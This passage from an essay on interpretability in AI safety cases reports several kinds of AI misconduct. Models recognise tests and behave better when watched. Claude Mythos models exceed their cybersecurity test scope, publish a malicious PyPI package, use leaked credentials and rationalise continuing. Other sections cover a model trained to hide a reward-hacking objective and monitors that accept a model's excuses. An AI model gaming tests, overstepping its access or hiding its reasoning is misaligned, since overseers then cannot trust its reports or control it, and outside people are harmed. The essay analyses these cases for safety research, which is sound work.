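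Sparse training could make worst-case error bounds tighter. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 errors of equal size with random signs. The worst case, in which all the signs agree, is √4,096 = 64 times the typical total. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, about four inputs remain, and the worst case is only twice the typical total. If these factors multiplied over ten layers, a worst-case bound would be about 1,000 times too high for the sparse network and about 10¹⁸ times too high for the dense one. This rough calculation ignores attention, but it suggests that a readable network might also be easier to verify.

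AI-written proofs could be useful sooner for the conventional software around a network. Engineers who want a simple, highly assured program to block dangerous commands can now get more of it verified for the same money.

### Trusting work that an AI did

An assessor can accept a machine-checked proof no matter who wrote it, because a fairly small program checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. The program would reject a false step from either a careless AI or a deceptive one. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines about Fermat's last theorem to trust the result.

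People do have to read what the AI claims to have proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of an AI that had to formalise the deliberately wrong statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The AI's version required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Since the condition is never true, anything follows from it, and a checker would accept a proof of the false statement.

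An AI can also misdescribe the program. When one team asked Claude for a formal model of how a particular database keeps its copies consistent, it produced roughly the textbook version, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty shifts to choosing the right model and specification.

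An AI's explanation of a network has no such checker. Of the functions for Pythia-70m's weights, thirty times as many passed on the text they came from as passed reliably on new text. An assessor would therefore want a separate group to test an AI's explanations, both on new inputs and by intervening on the original network.

Researchers can avoid some of this testing when they can turn the AI's explanation into a compact proof, because the proof's guarantee holds even if the explanation is mistaken. So far, they can do this only for very small networks.

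## What can partial understanding contribute to a safety case?

A developer who can't prove anything about a large model may still understand parts of it well enough to strengthen a safety case. Suppose a company argues that its AI agent won't sabotage the code it writes. The agent behaved well in 1,000 test tasks, and the company infers that it will also behave well in real use.

This inference holds only if the agent treats tests and real work alike. Researchers could support that assumption directly by showing that no representation of "this is a test" in the network affects the agent's decisions. They could check the tests by suppressing that representation and rerunning the tasks. Or they could search for a defeater, safety engineers' term for a reason an argument fails, such as a trigger phrase that the tests didn't include.

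Partial understanding is best suited to finding defeaters. One confirmed trigger refutes the company's argument, even if no one understands the rest of the network. It is much harder to support the claim that no representation of testing affects the model's behavior, because that is a claim of absence.

### From sketches to risk reports

*Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, divides arguments that an AI system is safe into four groups: the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent it from causing one, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. Interpretability matters most for the third group, because a capable system might behave well only when it expects to be watched.

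Later that year, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which considered a hypothetical future model capable of sabotage. One sketch based its argument for the model's safety on mechanistic interpretability, another on monitoring and other controls, and the third on an analysis of what training had rewarded. Researchers hoped to be able to make these arguments one day.

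In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) assessed a real model, Claude Opus 4, for the risk that its misaligned actions would lead to catastrophe. The assessment was a pilot, and the company noted that its safety policy did not yet depend on the result. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the assessment and saw additional evidence. According to Anthropic, both agreed with the estimated level of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

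Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* comes closer to a full safety case. Its argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims, none of which is specifically about interpretability. Interpretability contributes through the alignment assessment, which is one of four supports for the claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Another claim is that even if this conclusion is wrong, other safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

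### An audit with a planted objective

An assessor can use internal evidence to support a step in such an argument only if they know how often the methods find an existing problem. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known attempt to measure this, the red-team and blue-team exercise that Amodei described.

The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. They used invented documents to teach it about supposed errors, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to add chocolate where it didn't belong, and it also exploited errors that it had read about but never practised exploiting. The researchers then trained it not to admit what it was doing.

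Four teams, none of which knew the objective, then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searching the training data and trying to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

This is good evidence that access matters. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included the documents about reward models. Three successes also do not establish a high detection rate. If a method finds a planted objective with probability p, three teams will all succeed with probability p³, which is still 5 per cent when p is only 0.37. The teams also all studied the same model, so their results are little evidence of how they would have done with a different objective.

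### Tests that the model recognised

In the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, internal evidence was used to check behavioural tests. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour was zero. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this was because the model had become much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested.

Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition with a very simple kind of steering. They compared the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test with those on a prompt saying that it was talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model worked:

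v = h_test − h_real

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the activation vector at some point in the network, and α controls how much of the difference v to remove. With recognition suppressed, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of tests.

The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because at a rate of 8 per cent, 100 independent tests would all come out clean only about once in 4,000 attempts. The original score of zero was therefore poor evidence of how the model would behave when it did not suspect a test, and an argument that relied on it would have failed at that step.

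However, the 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, because the tests describe unusual situations designed to tempt the model, and subtracting v may also disturb other things, such as the model's caution. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic concluded that the model's better behaviour under observation was not malicious, but an assessor can see that the tests were unreliable without settling the motive.

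Other testers face the same problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The models could tell such tests from real use when prompted to do so. Anthropic has continued to address this problem with methods that examine a model's internals, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring and inhibiting the model's unspoken awareness of being tested.

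### What internal evidence added after the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a package with harmful code to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

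Anthropic at first said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. In a longer assessment in September, the company withdrew this interpretation and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The investigators used two interpretability tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of explanation, which sometimes contains made-up claims. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word. The table compares these tools with the other methods they applied to Mythos 5.

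| Method | Main result |
|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | It clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in 1% of actions |
| Showing each piece of evidence separately to another copy of the model | The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems |
| Adding signs of realism just before the model committed to its plan | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but went outside its test environment about as often as before (45%) |
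| T-lens | Words such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text |
| NLA | In 44 of 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated (19%), the explanation said that it was real |

Most of the case against Mythos 5 comes from the reruns and the separate copies. They show that the model could recognise the evidence, but that doing so made little difference to what it did next. Only an explicit statement that a server was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

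The interpretability tools instead provide evidence on whether the model privately doubted what it wrote. The T-lens result is about one extra position in 30. The NLA result is larger, but its value as evidence depends on how often an NLA outputs "this is real" when the model has no such thought. Anthropic called the results "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive".

The investigators also asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions and looked for signs that it was rationalising. Of the 2,430 answers that described its actions as harmless, 103 (about 4 per cent) showed stable signs of this. For some of them, the NLA's output described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that this may only describe the text, because the model was writing out an argument for continuing.

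Another model, an internal one that had attacked outside systems in a separate incident, gave similar results. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but carried on with its task in 210 of those. Ten of the 210 showed stable signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is useful only if there were many such answers, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would contain no sign about half the time.

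The internal evidence modestly supported a conclusion the investigators had reached by other means. They said they trusted the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and questioned the model. Its behaviour was enough to establish that it often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

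### Why written reasoning is no longer enough

Written reasoning is easier to interpret than activations, but the incidents showed that monitoring it can still fail. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read models' reasoning after the event, would have caught the attacks. They missed the one by Mythos 5 because the monitor, like the model itself, accepted the argument that everything was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

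Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought (written reasoning) to the program that rewards a model during training. The error affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If that program rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write it without changing what it does. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview accordingly has sections on "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping".

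A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

The system card for Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, also reports whether this awareness affects decisions. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached this level, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

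cheema's complaint is that the card hardly says how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. The size of the correction depends on which tests the model recognises. If awareness prevented all misbehaviour in 43 per cent of transcripts, and the other 57 per cent were typical, the true rate would be the measured rate divided by 0.57, or about 1.75 times as high. But the Institute for Security and Technology says that Mythos Preview's awareness rose sharply in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. If the model recognises nearly all of those, the remaining transcripts can't reveal how it would behave in them.

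Developers state conclusions from internal evidence with varying confidence. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses "indicate" that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. This wording is firmer than the September assessment's "weakly suggestive", but the September finding was about knowing that a target is real, not knowing that an action breaks the rules.

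In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". In November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk from the newer model remained low, but wrote that judgements about such risk categories still come down to "vibes". Neither rating comes with a calculation of how much the internal evidence contributed.

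Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* quotes a more basic objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A brilliant candidate for the civil service in imperial China would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics, because predicting what examiners want is a matter of ability. Yudkowsky argues that researchers would have to decode a model's preferences to know what they are, and can't yet do this even for preferences as simple as a thermostat's. The methods above are consistent with this criticism, because they can detect that a model has recognised a test, which gives an assessor reason to distrust the result, but they can't show what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the test.

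### What regulators ask for

Regulators generally ask developers to assess risks but let them choose the methods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, simulations and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Its examples of safety measures include techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" and emerging ways to make written reasoning more transparent. Developers can include interpretability results in the report the code requires, but they don't have to.

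California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results, but it doesn't require them to use interpretability.

Aviation is somewhat further along. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published machine learning guidance that treats explainability as part of assurance, alongside evidence about data, training and testing. EASA asks for explanations that engineers and accident investigators can use, but they don't have to be mechanistic. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous ones.

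Interpretability is therefore optional supporting evidence under these rules. None of them specifies how faithful or complete an explanation must be before an assessor may rely on it.

### Why two checks don't simply multiply

A developer who has both behavioural tests and internal evidence will want to combine them. Suppose the tests miss 10 per cent of dangerous models, and an internal check also misses 10 per cent. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 1 per cent get past both. The correct formula has a second term:

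P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two methods' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both methods always miss the same models.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | About 1 in 10,000 |
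| 0.5 | 5.5% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

A weak correlation between methods' misses has a limited effect on the chance that they all miss a problem when the methods are fairly unreliable, but it dominates that chance when they are very reliable. A correlation of 0.1 can then make a joint miss 100 times as likely as it would be if the methods missed independently. So the better the individual methods are, the more an assessor needs to know about what they have in common.

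A second check can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example of a clean scan, passing one check of this quality lowered the probability of a hidden problem from 10 to 1.1 per cent. Passing a second lowers it to 0.11 per cent if the two checks' misses are independent, and to about 0.6 per cent if the misses have a correlation of 0.5.

Tests and internal checks usually examine the model in the same scenarios, so both miss a mechanism that stays inactive in all of them. Anthropic's testing before release did not warn of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. The company says it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted scope. A better tool for reading activations would not have helped, because the tests had not produced the relevant activations.

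AI graders are another shared weakness. Anthropic relied on them heavily to classify the models' reasoning and answers, and could not check all of their judgements by hand. A grader that accepts a model's excuses could distort both the behavioural results and the interpretation of the internal ones.

The same difficulty applies to the *Risk Report*, which uses four lines of evidence to support its claim that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic says that two of these each make such misalignment "unlikely" on their own, and the other two "somewhat unlikely". Together they are stronger only to the extent that they could not all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if earlier Claude models had a fault that nobody knows how to detect, experience with those models and the assessment of a new one would both be falsely reassuring.

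Developers can reduce the correlation by running internal checks on records of real use as well as on tests, giving the two kinds of check to separate teams, and not training a model against the signals that the internal check relies on. They can also estimate how often both methods fail together by planting many different flaws and applying both methods to each. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one planted flaw in 100 escapes both, they would need about 300 flawed models without a single joint miss, and Marks and colleagues' audit used only one model.

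## Does interpretability have to be complete to reduce risk?

A check that misses some dangerous models can still prevent accidents by catching others. How much the gaps matter depends on what people use interpretability for. Researchers call the ways their work might make AI safer "theories of impact". They disagree about which are realistic and how complete an explanation each one needs.

### Which routes need complete understanding

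In 2022, Neel Nanda listed about 20 such routes in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. Some are technical, such as auditing a model for deception or using interpretability tools during training. Others work through people. For example, evidence from inside a model might help regulators write rules or persuade sceptics that a danger is real. Nanda also included scientific routes, such as predicting what future AI systems will be like.

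The table sorts the main technical and scientific routes into six groups.

| Route | Example | Does it need near-complete understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a model | Showing that an email assistant never leaks a password | Yes, unless someone can prove that the unexplained parts don't matter |
| Detecting deception | Finding out whether a model has a hidden goal | Not to find one, but yes to rule one out |
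| Monitoring | Flagging suspicious actions while a model is in use | No, though some harmful actions will get through |
| Diagnosing failures | Finding out why a model added a security flaw to a program | No, only the causes of that action |
| Improving training | Discouraging a model from learning an unwanted habit | No, but the model may learn to get round an incomplete method |
| Building general science | Learning how training gives models their goals | No, because single findings can be useful |

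An incomplete method can reduce risk when it is used for monitoring. Google DeepMind suggests using probes as the first of several layers of monitoring, because they reuse computations the model already performs and so add very little extra work. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a probe flags eight of the ten along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A slower monitor that uses more computation then has to examine about 10,000 actions instead of a million, so the developer stops most of the harm with about a hundredth of the computation needed to examine everything.

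Two harmful actions a day still get past the probe, which is unacceptable if a single one could be catastrophic. The probe is more useful against a model that keeps trying, since one detected attempt may be enough to expose it. If the probe has a 20 per cent chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, it will miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times. But if the model has found a trick that the probe never detects, further attempts won't make detection more likely.

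### Segerie's objections

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, argued against most of these routes in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). His broadest objection was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. For example, to find out whether a model deceives people, researchers could put it in a situation where deception would help it achieve a goal and see what it does.

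This objection was strong at first. Much of the early evidence that models can deceive people came from behavioural tests, and Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders performed worse than a simple probe. The objection became harder to defend in 2025, when researchers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and found that its perfect test results had been misleading.

Natural language autoencoders are a more recent counterexample. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable.

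The descriptions were still useful. They revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so, when Anthropic audited the model before its release. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. In an automated benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data. This is better evidence for interpretability than the audit by Marks and colleagues, in which every successful team had the training data. But it is only one benchmark, and Karvonen and colleagues found no clear gain from internal tools when agents had to predict a model's behaviour.

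Segerie also doubted that interpretability would help predict future systems, and this objection has held up better. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues explained did predict failures on longer lists, but only in the same model. There is no good example of interpretability reliably predicting what the next model will be able to do or what goals it will have.

He also argued that people would still be in danger even if they understood their models completely, because many of the risks don't involve a deceptive AI. For example, a criminal could misuse a model that its developers understand perfectly. That is true, but it applies to most technical safety work. More understanding could still help, even though complete understanding would not be enough.

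Segerie was also sceptical of "microscope AI", which means studying a network to learn what it knows instead of letting it act. Schut and colleagues (2023) have since found concepts in the chess program AlphaZero that they could teach to expert players. Segerie admired the result, but expected future AI systems to explain such concepts themselves, making microscope AI unnecessary for this purpose. A developer who doesn't trust those explanations would still have a use for microscope AI.

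He later softened some of his other criticisms. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he no longer thought that auditing a model for deception with interpretability was out of reach, though he still thought it was much harder than auditing without it. He was still not convinced that anyone could show a model to be safe by listing its features.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

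Nanda had also become less hopeful about complete understanding. When he appeared on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2025, the host, Robert Wiblin, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". According to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post that quotes the episode, Nanda said that models had turned out to be complex and messy in many ways, and that "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough" to give robust guarantees.

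In December 2025, the team Nanda leads at Google DeepMind announced its move to pragmatic interpretability, which means applying partial understanding to concrete safety problems and judging the work by its results. One reason was that models had started doing things that safety researchers used to discuss only in theory, such as behaving well because they detect a test, so researchers could try their methods on the real problem.

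Nanda, Smith and colleagues also thought they had been measuring progress badly. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, comparing them by how accurately each reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great success, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered. The team thinks it would have learned much more, and sooner, from proxy tasks.

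A proxy task stands in for the real goal and has a measurable result. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing one by asking whether success at it would make you believe you had made progress on the real goal. Stopping a model from recognising when it is being tested meets this criterion, because the audit of a real model depended on it. Smith and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it involves no reverse-engineering.

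In a companion post, Google DeepMind writes that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore looks for uses that don't require completeness or precision. It describes one such use as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".

Suppose a model adds a security flaw to the code that monitors it. The developers need to know whether this was sabotage or a mistake. If they think sabotage has a 10 per cent chance, and then find a representation of avoiding detection that would appear in 60 per cent of sabotage cases but only 5 per cent of mistakes, the probability of sabotage rises to

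(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57 per cent.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to about 94 per cent. The developers can reach this conclusion without understanding the rest of the network, but they need realistic figures for how often the representation appears in each case. For a new kind of failure, they may have to guess those figures.

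Reasoning models have made complete reverse-engineering even harder. Most circuits describe a single pass through a network, which produces one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, choosing each one partly at random and using it as input for the ones that follow. Google DeepMind says it doesn't yet know how to explain such a computation satisfactorily.

One partial method shows which steps in a model's reasoning led to its answer, but not how the network produced those steps. Researchers can rerun the model 100 times from just before a sentence in its reasoning and 100 times from just after it. If the share of right answers rises from 40 to 90 per cent, the sentence probably mattered. With 100 runs from each point, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

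Smith and colleagues argue that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on pragmatic work. They don't claim that complete understanding is impossible, and they write that more ambitious goals might be achievable with enough time and investment and that research on them should continue.

### Why Anthropic's team changed course

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track towards his MRI for AI. By 3 December 2026, when Lindsey set out the new priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, the emphasis had moved to current safety work.

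Lindsey attributes much of the change to new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will need monitors that read activations directly. When a model misbehaves, investigators also want to know what it was "thinking", and the company has to explain the causes clearly to the public.

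These reasons would justify the change even if Anthropic expected to understand its models completely in 20 years, because it has to decide now whether to release its next model. The team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

The two teams' decisions are therefore better evidence about what is useful soon than about what is eventually possible. DeepMind's decision is somewhat more discouraging because it was partly a response to disappointing results. But those results mostly concerned sparse autoencoders, and some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from them. Cammarata thinks the field went wrong when it began using a second model to extract lists of features. He expects the outlook to be far better than he had feared if researchers return to the network's own neurons and use large numbers of AI agents to run the experiments.

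### The case for ambitious research

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding neural networks. Writing in a personal capacity, he accepts that this may be impossible, but thinks the payoff would be large enough to justify the attempt.

Gao compares partial methods to debugging with print statements, which show the programmer a few values at a time and may give a misleading picture. A debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect it, can reveal many false assumptions at once. He expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be.

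He also argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working on a more capable model, perhaps without warning. Similarly, someone who repairs a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know what will break it again. Methods validated on proxy tasks have this weakness. For example, the steering that worked on Sonnet 4.5 might fail on a later model that represents tests in several different ways. Anthropic was still using related methods in 2026, but we can't infer from that when they will fail.

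A commenter on Gao's essay adds that many pragmatic methods find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which encourages models to hide the signal. In the earlier scan example, 100 of 1,000 models had a hidden problem, and discarding the 90 that the scan caught left a problem in only 1.1 per cent of the rest. Suppose the developers instead train those 90 until they pass the scan, and that this removes the problem in half of them and teaches the other half to hide it. Then 55 of the 1,000 models, or 5.5 per cent, have a problem that the scan can't detect.

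Google DeepMind acknowledges this danger in its plans to use a model's internals during training, and writes that enough training pressure will break any such method. It is most hopeful about gentle interventions that steer a model towards one solution when another is about as easy to learn. It also wants researchers to compare these interventions with the simpler option of improving the training data.

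Complete understanding might be harder to evade, because developers could fix the cause of a problem instead of suppressing its symptoms. Nobody has shown this for a large model, and a network could in principle learn to disguise its computations from any method.

Ambitious research also needs a way to measure its progress. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that researchers can already do this by testing whether explanations are faithful, for example by replacing a network's activations with simulations based on explanations of them. Every method currently scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so they use weaker tests and try to work up to stricter ones.

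There has been progress on that scale. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP layers. Gao's team can now explain behaviours that he considers roughly as complex with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, these circuits come from models the team trained to be sparse, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of network. Gao hopes that the same approach could produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that this would teach researchers how to do the same for GPT-2.

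Another commenter doubts that "full understanding" is attainable, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Being able to answer any particular question about the model, given plenty of time, would not solve this. To be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, and that again requires all the detail. If Gao would settle for answers that are much more reliable than today's but not certain, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter disagrees with Gao more about what researchers should promise than about what they should do next. The commenter likes most of the research that Gao recommends and thinks much of it is more likely to carry over to future systems.

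Proxy tasks may also reward the wrong research. Yogesh points out in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that interpretability takes more work than methods that ignore the model's internals, yet has to compete with them on these tasks. Projects then survive by outperforming the alternatives, whether or not they help anyone understand the network. Yogesh cites natural language autoencoders as a method that provides neither understanding nor practical value, since nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it, and the description may be invented. The criticism is fair about understanding but too harsh about usefulness, given the benchmark on which agents with these tools beat the baselines.

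A commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected to choosing research by its theory of impact at all. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that AI developers can reduce risk substantially without a scientific revolution. Which side is right depends a lot on how much time is left, because a theory that takes 30 years to develop would do little to help someone decide whether to release a model next month.

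### What the research might cost

Some critics think interpretability could do harm. Segerie worried in 2023 that a better understanding of networks would help companies build more powerful ones. He later decided he had probably been wrong, because interpretability had not noticeably improved AI's capabilities and seemed more useful for removing abilities from a model than for adding them. He didn't rule out that it might one day lead to a much more efficient way of training. A complete theory of how networks work seems more likely to do that than a probe that detects harmful requests.

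Interpretability also takes up researchers who could do other work. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These estimates are rough, and some people may belong to both groups.

Segerie thought that too many newcomers were choosing interpretability, and wanted more of them to work on tests for dangerous abilities, public demonstrations of AI risks, and policy. When he taught, even rough introductions to interpretability interested his students more than carefully prepared classes on risk. But someone good at analysing networks may not be as good at drafting regulations, so moving people between fields would help less than one might expect from the number moved.

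The same trade-off exists within the field. If ambitious research had a one in 20 chance of halving a risk, it would reduce that risk by 2.5 per cent on average, as much as a pragmatic project certain to reduce it by 2.5 per cent. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to justify abandoning either kind of research. The first few people to work on a neglected approach also usually achieve more than the next few to join a crowded one.

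False confidence is a more immediate danger. Segerie complained that people exaggerated interpretability's achievements and judged them more generously than those of other research, and that companies could use the work to appear more careful than they are. Even honest, accurate results can make the world less safe if developers overreact to them.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden problem, and the developer restricts it so tightly that such a problem would cause a disaster only 1 per cent of the time. The overall risk of disaster is 0.1 per cent. The developer then searches 70 per cent of the model, as in the earlier example, and finds nothing, which correctly lowers the chance of a hidden problem to about 4 per cent. Reassured, the developer relaxes the restrictions, and a hidden problem would now cause a disaster 10 per cent of the time. The overall risk is now about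 0.4 per cent, four times what it was before the search. For the overall risk to fall, the developer would have to keep the chance that a hidden problem causes a disaster below about 2.5 per cent.
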